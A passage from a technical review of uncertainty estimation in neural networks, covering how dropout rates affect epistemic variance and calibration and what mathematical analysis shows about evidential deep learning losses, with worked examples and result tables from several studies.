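| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

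At a dropout rate of 0.8, the single unit hardly responds to the data, and its spread is smaller than at 0.5. A hundred units carrying the same information can tolerate this rate with little loss of accuracy.

### A fixed rate and a growing dataset

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but the variance formula does not include the number of training cases. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a network trained with a fixed dropout rate has exactly the same spread if every training case is copied a thousand times. Training minimises the average loss per case plus a penalty on the weights, and copying the data changes neither, so the same weights remain optimal.

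Osband and colleagues call their result "somewhat contrived", and real new data are of course not copies. The problem does not go away with real data, though. Suppose a model has a single weight and an input that is always 1, and the outcomes average 1 with a noise variance of 1. If the weight has a prior variance of 1, exact Bayesian inference gives it a variance of $1/(N+1)$ after $N$ cases. The formulas in *Deep Insights* give the corresponding variance under dropout:

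| Training cases | Exact variance | Dropout at a rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.090 |

Dropout's uncertainty is roughly right for ten cases but 900 times too large for 10,000. Its variance even rises slightly as the data accumulate, because the prior shrinks the weight less.

A real network has more freedom than this, because it can respond to new data by rearranging its weights so that dropping units matters less. But Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) point out in *Concrete Dropout* that this freedom is limited. At a fixed dropout rate, the network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it could not fit the data with all weights at zero.

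### Tuned and learned rates

A modeller can choose the dropout rate again whenever the data change, and the rate then depends on the data. Gal and Ghahramani used rates of only 0.05 and 0.005 for networks with 50 hidden units, because both the networks and most of the datasets were small. Even at such low rates, switching dropout off on 506 records of Boston house prices raised the RMSE from 2.97 to 3.07 and lowered the average log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59 (higher is better). The difference in RMSE is well within the standard error of 0.19, so the evidence that dropout improves the uncertainty estimates is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

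*Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate falls to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. The one-weight example shows why. With unlimited data, the mean output is $1-p$, so the squared error is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The remaining loss is their sum, $p$, which is zero only when no units are dropped.

Searching for a good rate is expensive, since every candidate needs its own training run. With five candidate rates for each of four layers, there are 625 combinations. Gal and colleagues instead adjust the rates during training, along with the weights. Ordinary dropout does not allow this, because a unit that is either on or off gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. They replace the on-off switch with a number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to one of the ends. They also add a term to the loss for each layer, proportional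 to

$$-\frac{K}{N}H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

where $K$ is the number of inputs to the layer and $N$ the number of training cases. $H$ is largest at $p=0.5$, so the term pulls the rate towards 0.5, while the need to fit the data pulls it towards 0. The pull towards 0.5 is strong in wide layers and fades as data accumulate.

Gal and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 1,024 units on points from a straight line with added noise. With 10 points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, the epistemic uncertainty had fallen, and the estimated standard deviation of the noise was close to the true value of 1. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew. The rates in the later layers rose with the number of units.

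This answers the objection about the direction of change but not about its size. In the one-weight example, the loss in *Deep Insights*, which contains the same kind of entropy term, gives a best dropout rate of 44% with one training case, 1% with ten and almost zero with 100. With ten cases the variance is then 0.009, a tenth of what it should be. With 100 it is almost zero, while the exact value is 0.0099. A single weight is an extreme case, since the rates in wide layers stay high for longer as training cases are added. But Osband and colleagues are right that learning the rate does not guarantee a limit on the error relative to exact inference.

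Learning the dropout rate has also had mixed results in practice. On nine small regression datasets, learned rates gave a better log-likelihood than standard dropout on four and a worse one on five. Fitting the noise variance well sometimes mattered more. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, Gal and colleagues raised the log-likelihood from −2.30 to −0.84 by fitting the variance to convergence, compared with −1.48 for standard dropout. On street scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 67.4% with learned rates, 67.2% with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and 65.8% without dropout, and calibration also improved. The main benefit seems to be the time saved, which Gal and colleagues put at weeks for large vision models.

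### A higher rate for simulated carbon

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, raised the dropout rate to see whether this would correct overconfidence. Their networks have three hidden layers of 128 units and predict the energy of carbon atoms and the forces on them. The study used 4,788 arrangements of atoms from diamond, graphite and graphene. The dropout ensemble had 100 members and a baseline rate of 0.1.

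This dropout rate worked well on atomic arrangements like those in training, where the average uncertainty matched or exceeded the average error. By contrast, an ensemble trained on resampled data was often overconfident about forces. A harder test was to stretch and compress a whole crystal by up to 10% and compare the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical calculations. For diamond, most of the reference energies fell more than one standard deviation from the prediction, whereas only about a third would if the uncertainty were calibrated. The networks also got the shape of the energy curve wrong, predicting that the energy would level off as the crystal was stretched instead of rising.

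Higher dropout rates widened the uncertainty band and brought it closer to the actual errors, mainly for stretched diamond. For compressed diamond, neither the error nor the uncertainty changed much. At a rate of 80%, the networks no longer learned the energy curve. Their predictions were nearly constant and varied little between runs. The single unit in the example above fails the same way, with a flat response and a shrinking spread.

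At some intermediate rates, the predicted energy of stretched diamond did start to rise as it should. Kurniawan and colleagues regard this as incidental and advise against tuning the rate to improve accuracy. They also found that under extreme compression, the uncertainty fell while the error kept growing, in all four kinds of ensemble they studied. Changing the dropout rate could not fix this, because a wider uncertainty band helps only where the spread has the right pattern but the wrong size.

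### Rates of 0.1 and 0.6 against a deep ensemble

In *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023) compared two dropout rates with a deep ensemble of ten networks on six classification datasets. They applied dropout only in the last layer and sampled ten predictions. For the four image datasets, they used a small network, MobileNetV2 (3.4 million weights), and a large one, VGG16 (138 million). Each cell gives the accuracy and the ECE of the average forecast.

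| Data and network | Single network | Dropout 0.1 | Dropout 0.6 | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 78.0%, 0.019 | 77.4%, 0.061 | 30.4%, 0.020 | 83.3%, 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 84.4%, 0.083 | 84.8%, 0.082 | 83.6%, 0.095 | 87.5%, 0.004 |
| Caltech-101, MobileNetV2 | 94.8%, 0.014 | 93.8%, 0.008 | 93.4%, 0.013 | 96.3%, 0.018 |
| Caltech-101, VGG16 | 92.9%, 0.040 | 92.2%, 0.019 | 92.6%, 0.016 | 95.0%, 0.023 |
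| Caltech-256, MobileNetV2 | 78.3%, 0.064 | 78.2%, 0.047 | 74.0%, 0.020 | 83.8%, 0.036 |
| Caltech-256, VGG16 | 75.5%, 0.095 | 74.6%, 0.065 | 74.3%, 0.011 | 81.3%, 0.033 |
| Plant photographs, MobileNetV2 | 48.4%, 0.130 | 43.6%, 0.087 | 43.8%, 0.020 | 59.7%, 0.099 |
| Plant photographs, VGG16 | 40.9%, 0.136 | 41.6%, 0.101 | 39.3%, 0.057 | 54.9%, 0.105 |
| Bacteria | 87.9%, 0.051 | 84.0%, 0.150 | 84.1%, 0.209 | 89.3%, 0.144 |
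| Proteins | 80.0%, 0.045 | 79.1%, 0.079 | 81.2%, 0.039 | 80.8%, 0.076 |

The higher dropout rate gave a lower calibration error than the lower rate in seven of the ten comparisons. It also gave a lower calibration error than the deep ensemble in eight, but the deep ensemble was the more accurate of the two in nine, often by a wide margin. A modeller who chose by ECE alone would use a dropout rate of 0.6 for the plant photographs and lose about 16 percentage points of accuracy.

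The worst case is MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. At a dropout rate of 0.6, its accuracy was only 30%, compared with 78% for the single network, yet the two had practically the same ECE. Its predictions were well calibrated but nearly useless. The dropout rate may not fully explain the low accuracy, since MobileNetV2 reached 93% on Caltech-101 at the same rate, and a failed training run would produce similar results.

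Dropout lowers confidence because averaging over runs pulls probabilities towards 50%. For example, log-odds of 2 give a probability of 88%. If the log-odds vary between runs with the standard deviations in the first table (0.33, 1 and 2 at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8), the average probability is about 88%, 84% and 78%. As in other ensembles, lower confidence improves calibration only if the network was overconfident. That would explain why the ECE for the bacteria rose from 0.051 to 0.150 and then 0.209 as the rate went up.

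Mortier and colleagues also tested whether *some* weighted average of the ten predictions is calibrated. Their test accepted this in four of ten cases at a dropout rate of 0.1, eight at 0.6 and nine for the deep ensemble. They suggest that a higher rate makes the set of predictions more varied and so more likely to contain the true probabilities. That is plausible, but the test also accepted the network with 30% accuracy, so passing it is only a weak reason to prefer a model.

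### Diversity at the same rate

Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, explain the calibration of dropout by the diversity of its runs. For a yes-or-no outcome, they write the squared calibration error of the average forecast $H$ as

$$\overline{\mathrm{MSE}}-\overline{\alpha}+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[y\mid H]\bigr)-\mathrm{Var}(y),$$

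where $\overline{\mathrm{MSE}}$ is the average squared error of the runs and $\overline{\alpha}$ is the variance between them. They conclude that more diversity means less calibration error if the accuracy of the individual runs stays the same.

Diversity improves the calibration of overconfident runs, which is what Zhang and colleagues had, but averaging runs that are already calibrated can make calibration worse. This is because diversity also affects the third term, which measures how well the average forecast separates cases. The two calibrated rain networks, for example, use independent evidence and each give 70% or 30%. Averaging them adds 0.017 of diversity but raises the third term by 0.029, so the squared calibration error rises from 0 to 0.012.

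Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that dropping units in groups can also increase the variance, without a higher dropout rate. Neighbouring units in an image network carry much the same information, so dropping a single one removes little. Zhang and colleagues instead dropped blocks of 3 × 3 units, whole channels (the output of one image filter) or whole layers. In the variance formula, if nine units each contribute 1, dropping them separately gives a sum of squares of 9, while dropping them together gives 9² = 81, nine times the variance at the same rate.

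On CIFAR-100, with 30 runs for each kind of dropout and five networks in the deep ensemble, the results were:

| Method | Best rate | Accuracy | ECE | Agreement between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 74.6% | 0.157 | – |
| Ordinary dropout | 0.20 | 74.7% | 0.093 | 0.79 |
| Blocks | 0.15 | 75.4% | 0.055 | 0.71 |
| Channels | 0.15 | 75.4% | 0.036 | 0.69 |
| Layers | 0.25 | 76.2% | 0.031 | 0.72 |
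| Deep ensemble | – | 78.4% | 0.050 | 0.66 |

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement, which is 1 when all members get the same images right, using five members and setting all dropout rates to 0.1. Ordinary dropout had the most agreement and the worst calibration of the five combined methods. However, less agreement did not always come with better calibration, since the deep ensemble had the least agreement but only the third-lowest ECE.

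On both CIFAR datasets, raising the rate of ordinary dropout could improve calibration further, but it badly worsened accuracy and negative log-likelihood. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, the best rate was 0.35, and ordinary dropout matched the deep ensemble in both accuracy (96.7% against 96.5%) and ECE (0.010 against 0.011).

Changing the dropout rate cannot achieve some kinds of diversity, because all the runs are variations on one trained network. In *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, Pop and Fulop (2018) found that a dropout network trained on digits was very confident about some images of letters. Combining three dropout networks with different starting weights gave more consistent uncertainties and removed many of the overconfident regions far from the training data.

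### When the rate matters

The dropout rate directly affects only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, so its importance depends on the size of that part. Suppose the aleatoric variance is 3 and the epistemic variance at a rate of 0.1 is 1. Raising the rate to 0.5 with the same weights multiplies the epistemic variance by nine, and the total standard deviation grows from 2 to 3.5. If the epistemic variance starts at 0.1 instead, the total standard deviation grows by only 12%. In classification, the total uncertainty depends on the spread only through the average probability, which may be one reason the rate mattered less for precipitation type than for the fluxes in the weather study by Schreck and colleagues.

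A sweep of dropout rates in *Deep Insights* shows the same dependence in a real network with four layers of 1,024 units. When the assumed noise variance was 0.02, the network without dropout could not account for the scatter in the data. Higher rates improved the fit until it deteriorated at 0.75. At 0.9, training did not converge. When the assumed noise variance was 0.1, a rate of 0.5 gave a worse log-likelihood than no dropout. With the lower assumed variance, dropout evidently made up for missing aleatoric variance, which can improve calibration but counts noise as epistemic uncertainty.

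Whether a dropout rate is high depends on the size of the network. If all the units in a layer contribute equally to a given output, a dropout rate of $p$ gives that output a variance proportional to $p/(1-p)$ divided by the number of units. A rate of 0.05 in a layer of 50 units gives the same variance as a rate of 0.52 in a layer of 1,024. This is a good reason not to copy a rate from a paper about a much larger network. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest studying whether wider or deeper networks would work with the rates that were too high for their layers of 128 units.

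The effect of the dropout rate also depends on whether the modeller changes it in training or only at prediction time, because training can offset much of the change. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. If the networks had equal weights, the standard deviation would be 50% larger at 0.2 than at 0.1. Early in training, the network with the lower rate had the smaller uncertainty, but by the end the two uncertainties were almost indistinguishable. But this was one small dataset, and *Deep Insights* gives the general rule that lower rates reduce the uncertainty of a network of fixed size.

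Changing the rate only at prediction time has a more predictable effect and needs no retraining. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) proposes this as a recalibration method for Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random numbers instead of switching them off. The modeller picks the rate with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data. In a single linear layer, changing the rate multiplies the epistemic variance of every case by the same factor, as standard scaling does. In a deep network, it can also shift the average forecast, because the later layers receive more or less noise than they did in training. The modeller should therefore check accuracy again at the new rate.

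## What mathematical analysis says an evidential network learns

A network with a fixed dropout rate can stay just as uncertain when its training set grows a thousandfold. Similarly, for many evidential losses, the evidence that an ideally trained network outputs depends on the loss weight λ that the modeller chooses, not on the number of training cases. The resulting uncertainty can still help rank forecasts, but its size does not measure how much the network has left to learn.

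### A target that ignores the amount of data

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove this for classification. Their result needs four premises:

1. For each input, the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha$.
2. The likelihood is categorical, which means that class $k$ occurs with probability $p_k$. The loss measures fit by $-\ln p_k$ for the class that occurred, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution.
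3. The loss adds a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the network's distribution from a fixed Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_0$, usually all 1.
4. The training data are unlimited, the network can produce any output for any input, and training finds the lowest possible loss.

For an input with true class probabilities $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$, the expected loss is

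$$E_{p\sim D(\alpha)}\Bigl[-\sum_{k}\eta_k\ln p_k\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[D(\alpha)\,\|\,D(\alpha_0)\bigr].$$

The density of $D(\alpha_0)$ is proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_{0,k}-1}$. Moving the first term inside the divergence multiplies this density by $\prod_k p_k^{\eta_k/\lambda}$, which gives another Dirichlet density. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[D(\alpha)\,\|\,D(\alpha_0+\eta/\lambda)\bigr].$$

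A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The ideal output is therefore $\alpha=\alpha_0+\eta/\lambda$.

This formula does not include the number of training cases. The evidence for all classes adds up to $1/\lambda$, so a modeller who sets $\lambda$ to 0.01 decides in advance to treat every forecast as if it were based on 100 observations.

Suppose that in certain conditions rain, snow, sleet and freezing rain have true probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and that $\alpha_0$ is 1 for each type:

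| λ | Ideal parameters | Probability of rain | $u$ | Aleatoric variance (rain) | Epistemic variance (rain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71, 21, 6, 6 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.215 | 0.0021 |
| 0.1 | 8, 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.229 | 0.0163 |
| 1 | 1.7, 1.2, 1.05, 1.05 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.187 | 0.0374 |

Changing λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the predicted probability of rain from 0.68 to 0.57 and raises its epistemic variance about eightfold, although the information about the weather is unchanged. The aleatoric variance also changes, which is equally wrong because its true value, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, depends only on the weather.

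The total evidence is the same for every input, so $u$ is too. For example, when λ is 0.01, $u$ is 0.04 both for conditions that always bring rain and for conditions that bring each type equally often. With an ideally trained network of this kind, one could not use $u$ to rank familiar cases.

The theorem covers belief matching, posterior networks and one version of prior networks. Their losses come from different principles, but Shen and colleagues show that all three are equivalent. The methods still differ in how the network computes its evidence and in whether it also trains on unfamiliar inputs.

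Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, reach the same target by interpreting the training as approximate Bayesian inference. They also show that a flexible network that memorises a limited training set assigns all its evidence for each case to that case's observed label. With λ at 0.01, a rainy training case gets the parameters (101, 1, 1, 1) and a predicted 97% chance of rain, even if the true chance is 70%. The total evidence, and therefore $u$, is the same as with unlimited data.

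### The squared-error loss

The formula does not apply to the loss that Sensoy and colleagues chose, for two reasons. First, their loss measures fit by squared error. Shen and colleagues show that the target is fixed in this case, but they find no simple expression for it. Second, the loss penalises evidence only for the incorrect classes, whereas the version that Shen and colleagues analyse penalises evidence for every class.

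The basic argument still holds. If a network can set its output separately for each input, the best output is the one with the lowest expected loss for that input. With unlimited data, this depends only on the true class probabilities and the loss. For a yes-or-no outcome and the penalty at full weight, a numerical search gives these results:

| True chance of rain | Best parameters (rain, no rain) | Forecast chance of rain | $u$ |
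|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1, 1.1 | 50% | 0.89 |
| 70% | 1.9, 1 | 65% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 5.4, 1 | 84% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 24.6, 1 | 96% | 0.08 |

Here $u$ differs between inputs, but it reflects aleatoric uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the outcome is. A network trained on a million cases with the same conditions, where rain fell in half of them, would still give those conditions a $u$ of 0.89.

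This may explain why $u$ did well in the discard test for precipitation type. Unpredictable conditions cause many of the errors, so a measure of predictability will rank forecasts well. If so, a high $u$ in the transition zone between rain and snow would not be a reason to collect more reports there.

### More training data, the same uncertainty

Real networks never reach the ideal output exactly, so Shen and colleagues tested the theorem by training evidential networks on samples of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more training data, but epistemic uncertainty on held-out data, measured by mutual information, stayed almost constant. The same happened on artificial data made of points in a plane. At their default λ of 0.0001, the target is 10,000 units of evidence per input, regardless of the training set's size.

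Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 that the epistemic uncertainty of evidential networks does not vanish with unlimited data. Shen and colleagues found a mistake in two of their proofs, which take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to be zero when it is minus infinity. One theorem fails once this is corrected. The other applied only when λ was large enough, but the fixed target implies a stronger version that applies to any positive λ.

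The fixed target holds only for inputs like those in training. Unless the modeller adds unfamiliar examples, the loss does not constrain the output far from the training data, so the evidence there depends on how the network extrapolates. Shen and colleagues therefore regard evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The total evidence is high for inputs like the training data and, if the network extrapolates well, low elsewhere, which is useful but not mathematically guaranteed.

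### A reference distribution

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for how large epistemic uncertainty should be. One draws many new training sets from the same source, each the same size as the original, trains an ordinary network on each, and records each network's forecast for a given input. The distribution of these forecasts is the *reference distribution*. If the forecast chance of rain mostly falls between 60% and 80%, then by this standard the distribution that an evidential network outputs should be about that wide.

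In the simplest case, the ordinary network learns how often it rained in the training cases with the same conditions. If the true chance of rain is 70% and there are $n$ such cases, the forecast has a variance of $0.21/n$, which is 0.021 for 10 cases, 0.0021 for 100 and 0.000021 for 10,000. An evidential network with λ at 0.01 has a target variance of 0.0021 regardless of $n$, which is correct only for conditions that occurred about 100 times.

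Jürgens and colleagues classify evidential losses by whether they average before or after scoring. An *inner* loss, such as the one for evidential regression, averages over the second-order distribution to get a single forecast, then scores that forecast. An *outer* loss, such as the one used by Sensoy and colleagues, scores every possible forecast, then averages the scores over that distribution.

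Without a penalty, an inner loss for classification cannot determine the amount of evidence, because Dirichlet parameters of (7, 2, 0.5, 0.5) and (70, 20, 5, 5) give the same average forecast and so the same loss. An outer loss without a penalty can be lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point, which means unlimited evidence.

A penalty on evidence prevents these extremes, but λ then determines the total epistemic uncertainty across the training cases, which Jürgens and colleagues call a budget. They prove that for any data source, the network's distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input. This result is weak because it leaves open whether a better λ would match the reference. The example of counting rainy cases is more worrying, because the λ that suits common conditions is wrong for rare ones.

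Jürgens and colleagues found large mismatches in a simulation. The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes and one input variable, ranging from 0 to 0.5. Over that range, the true probability rose from 50% to 90% and fell back. They approximated the reference by training an ordinary network on each of 100 new training sets. An evidential network with an outer loss and no penalty gave ranges that were far too narrow. Adding a penalty widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data. With an inner loss, retraining on the same data could give a very different range.

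Longer training did not fix the problem with the outer loss. Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 cases, and without a penalty, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

The reference distribution depends on the network's design and the training method, and it leaves out mistakes that every training set would produce, such as those from mislabelled wet snow. It is therefore not the true epistemic uncertainty, and Jürgens and colleagues do not claim that it is.

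Another difficulty is that nobody can draw 100 new sets of winter weather. A rough way to test the calibration of the epistemic part alone on real data would be to train the same method on two separate halves of the data. If the epistemic variances are right for that amount of data, the squared difference between the two networks' forecasts should on average equal the sum of their epistemic variances.

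### Why evidential regression works at all

The fixed-target theorem does not cover the regression loss of Amini and colleagues, but that loss has a worse problem. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that lowering $\nu$ and $\beta$ together can reduce the penalty on evidence without changing the likelihood part, so the loss keeps falling as $\nu$ approaches zero.

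The epistemic part is $1/(1+\nu)$ of the total variance, so it approaches 100% as $\nu$ approaches zero, however much data the network has seen. The flux networks of Schreck and colleagues had moved toward this limit, since most of their uncertainty was epistemic.

In practice, networks stop well short of this limit, and Meinert and colleagues investigated why the networks' uncertainties are often sensible. They repeated an experiment by Amini and colleagues, training 50 networks on 1,000 points from the curve $y=x^3$ with noise of standard deviation 3. The epistemic uncertainty was high outside the range of the training data, as it should be. But the aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, when it should have been 3 everywhere.

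The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so the networks had learned the noise level, but they wrongly treated the noise as epistemic uncertainty. With $\alpha$ near 2, as in this experiment, the published figures imply that about 97% of the variance counted as epistemic even where the aleatoric part was largest.

According to Meinert and colleagues, the epistemic uncertainty mainly reflects how fast the network learned. At each step, the penalty lowers $\nu$ in proportion to the current error, so $\nu$ falls further where the network fits the data slowly and errors stay large for longer. The first few passes through the data affect $\nu$ most, because the penalty lowers it less as the fit improves. Slow learning often goes with sparse data, so a low $\nu$ is a useful warning sign. However, $\nu$ does not estimate how many observations support a forecast, and it could change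 with the learning rate or the length of training.

Noise can also raise the estimated epistemic uncertainty, since it too causes large errors. Meinert and colleagues reduced this effect by dividing each error by the width of the Student-t distribution before applying the penalty. In a test where one half of the input range was ten times noisier than the other, noise affected the epistemic uncertainty less than it did with the original loss. They say this change does not fix the underlying problem.

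Their test on estimating distances in photographs of indoor scenes raises the question of whether the evidential loss is needed. The original epistemic uncertainty was almost the same as the width of the Student-t distribution, which is normally taken as a measure of noise. An ordinary network with a Gaussian variance output also gave useful results. Its standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 training steps. After 45,000 steps it was less well calibrated but better at separating familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones.

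### When ranking is enough

Many users need epistemic uncertainty only to rank cases, so its size doesn't matter to them. An example is a forecasting service that sends its most uncertain cases to a person. Meinert and colleagues make this point in defence of the method they criticise, and Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential networks detect unfamiliar inputs well.

The reply is convincing for such uses, and the discard tests on precipitation type support it. But it does not help someone who has to decide whether another winter of reports would improve the forecasts, or who wants to add the epistemic variance to the variance from other sources of error. A fixed threshold may also need to be reset after retraining with a new λ, because this can change $u$ for every case and therefore the number of cases sent to a person.

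### Training one network to imitate many

A more ambitious reply is to replace the fixed target with one that depends on the data. The modeller first trains an ensemble, then trains a single evidential network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the members' forecasts for each training input. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate others.

Suppose five ensemble members forecast a 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% chance of rain. These forecasts have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.02. The two-class Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and variance has parameters of 4.4 for rain and 6.6 for no rain. If more training data brought the members closer to agreement, with forecasts of 38%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 42%, the evidence would grow and the parameters would rise to about 480 and 720.

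Shen and colleagues tried three sources of forecasts, taking 100 sets from each: an ensemble with different starting weights, repeated runs of one dropout network, and networks trained on different random subsets of the data. They call the version that uses the third source bootstrap distillation. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and both AUROC columns are percentages. The first column shows how well the highest class probability identifies wrong answers. The second shows how well mutual information identifies images from outside the dataset, averaged over four other image sets.

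| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, wrong answers | AUROC, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, squared error | 89.9% | 89.7 | 92.9 |
| Evidential, belief matching | 88.7% | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| Evidential, Fisher-weighted | 88.2% | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Distilled from dropout runs | 89.1% | 89.3 | 87.8 |
| Distilled from an ensemble | 89.4% | 89.6 | 93.3 |
| Distilled from data subsets | 89.4% | 90.2 | 94.9 |

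The advantage of distillation, which Shen and colleagues consider clear, is small on these photographs, and the version based on dropout was the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. The advantage is larger on CIFAR-100, where the network distilled from an ensemble averaged an AUROC of 75.7 for unfamiliar images and no network trained with an ordinary evidential loss exceeded 70.6. The Fisher-weighted evidential network, which gives more weight to informative evidence, had the highest AUROC for identifying wrong answers on both datasets, but it made more mistakes than the networks distilled from an ensemble or from data subsets.

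More importantly, the epistemic uncertainty of the network distilled from data subsets fell steadily as the training set grew, which had not happened with the ordinary evidential losses.

The spread between the networks' forecasts may still be the wrong size. Shen and colleagues trained each network on a random 80% of the cases, drawn without replacement, whereas a standard bootstrap draws a full-sized sample with replacement. The variance of a simple average across these 80% subsets is only $0.2/0.8=0.25$ times its variance across new full-sized datasets. Different starting weights add some spread, but not necessarily the right amount.

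A Dirichlet distribution also simplifies the ensemble's disagreement, because its ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance must be the same for every class. If the members disagree about rain and snow but agree on a 20% chance of sleet, the imitating network must overstate the uncertainty about sleet, understate it for rain and snow, or both. The network learns to imitate the ensemble only on training inputs, so its output for unfamiliar weather is again an extrapolation.

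Distillation requires more training than a default deep ensemble, with 100 networks plus the one that imitates them instead of five. Using fewer than 100 reduces the training, but Shen and colleagues found that detection of unfamiliar images improved as the number of networks rose from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100. Prediction still takes one network and one run, which could justify the extra training for a flux network inside a climate model. Shen and colleagues did not list the 100-member ensemble itself among the methods they compared, so it is unclear how much quality the imitation loses.

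### Evidence from the density of the data

Carlotti and colleagues avoid training an ensemble by estimating how many training cases lie near each input. They train an ordinary classifier to predict the class probabilities $\hat\eta_k(x)$ and, separately, a model of the density $\hat f(x)$ of the inputs. With $n$ training cases, the evidence for class $k$ is

$$e_k(x)=n\,\hat f(x)\,\hat\eta_k(x).$$

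Evidence is high where training cases are dense, falls towards zero in empty regions, and grows with $n$. Carlotti and colleagues prove that if both estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, the Dirichlet distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities. Any classifier can be used, including a random forest.

This corrects the direction of change, but the size of the evidence still depends on an arbitrary choice. Converting a density to a count requires multiplying it by the volume of a neighbourhood, which the formula omits. Changing a temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit therefore divides both the density and the evidence by 1.8, although the data are the same. In effect, the size of the neighbourhood has replaced λ as the setting that determines how uncertain the network is.

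Carlotti and colleagues compared their method with deep ensembles on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and telescope spectra that the networks had to classify as galaxies or quasars. The Brier scores below are sums over the classes.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Deep ensemble | 99.4% | 0.010 | 98.3 (Japanese characters), 99.7 (other alphabets) |
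| Digits | Density-based evidence | 99.5% | 0.008 | 99.97, 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 96.1% | 0.059 | 90.7 (CIFAR-100), 96.3 (house numbers) |
| CIFAR-10 | Density-based evidence | 95.0% | 0.098 | 90.0, 96.6 |
| Spectra | Deep ensemble | 89.3% | 0.150 | 74.3 (stars) |
| Spectra | Density-based evidence | 89.3% | 0.156 | 67.9 |

The single network did better on the digits, the easiest task. The ensemble did better on CIFAR-10, where the single network's Brier score was two-thirds higher, and it was clearly better at recognising the stars. The difference on house numbers was within the variation between runs.

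The density estimate may cause much of the poor Brier score. When Carlotti and colleagues removed it and kept the same classifier, the score on CIFAR-10 improved from 0.098 to 0.083, but the network could no longer distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Low estimated densities pull even good forecasts towards equal probabilities for all classes. This worsens the score on familiar images but improves it on unfamiliar ones, where Carlotti and colleagues treat equal probabilities as the right answer. By that standard, the single network beat the ensemble, with Brier scores of 0.33 against 0.52 for CIFAR-100 images and 0.11 against 0.42 for images of house numbers.

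### Penalising evidence for every class

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, address a different problem. The penalty of Sensoy and colleagues does not limit evidence for the correct class, and a network that has learned to produce very large evidence may also do so for meaningless inputs. They therefore penalise evidence for all classes. They also compare only the direction of an image's features with a learned prototype for each class, so that unusually strong features cannot raise the evidence on their own.

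This does not remove the fixed target. The loss used by Tang and colleagues combines squared error with a penalty on all evidence, which is the version that Shen and colleagues analysed. Even with unlimited data, the amount of evidence depends on the penalty's weight. Tang and colleagues used validation data to choose a weight of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for blood cell images.

The method did well, however, at detecting unfamiliar images. With blood cells as the familiar data and three other kinds of medical image as the unfamiliar data, its average AUROC was 75.3. A deep ensemble of five averaged 51.7, which is close to guessing. The ensemble was slightly more accurate on the blood cells (90.2% against 89.7%).

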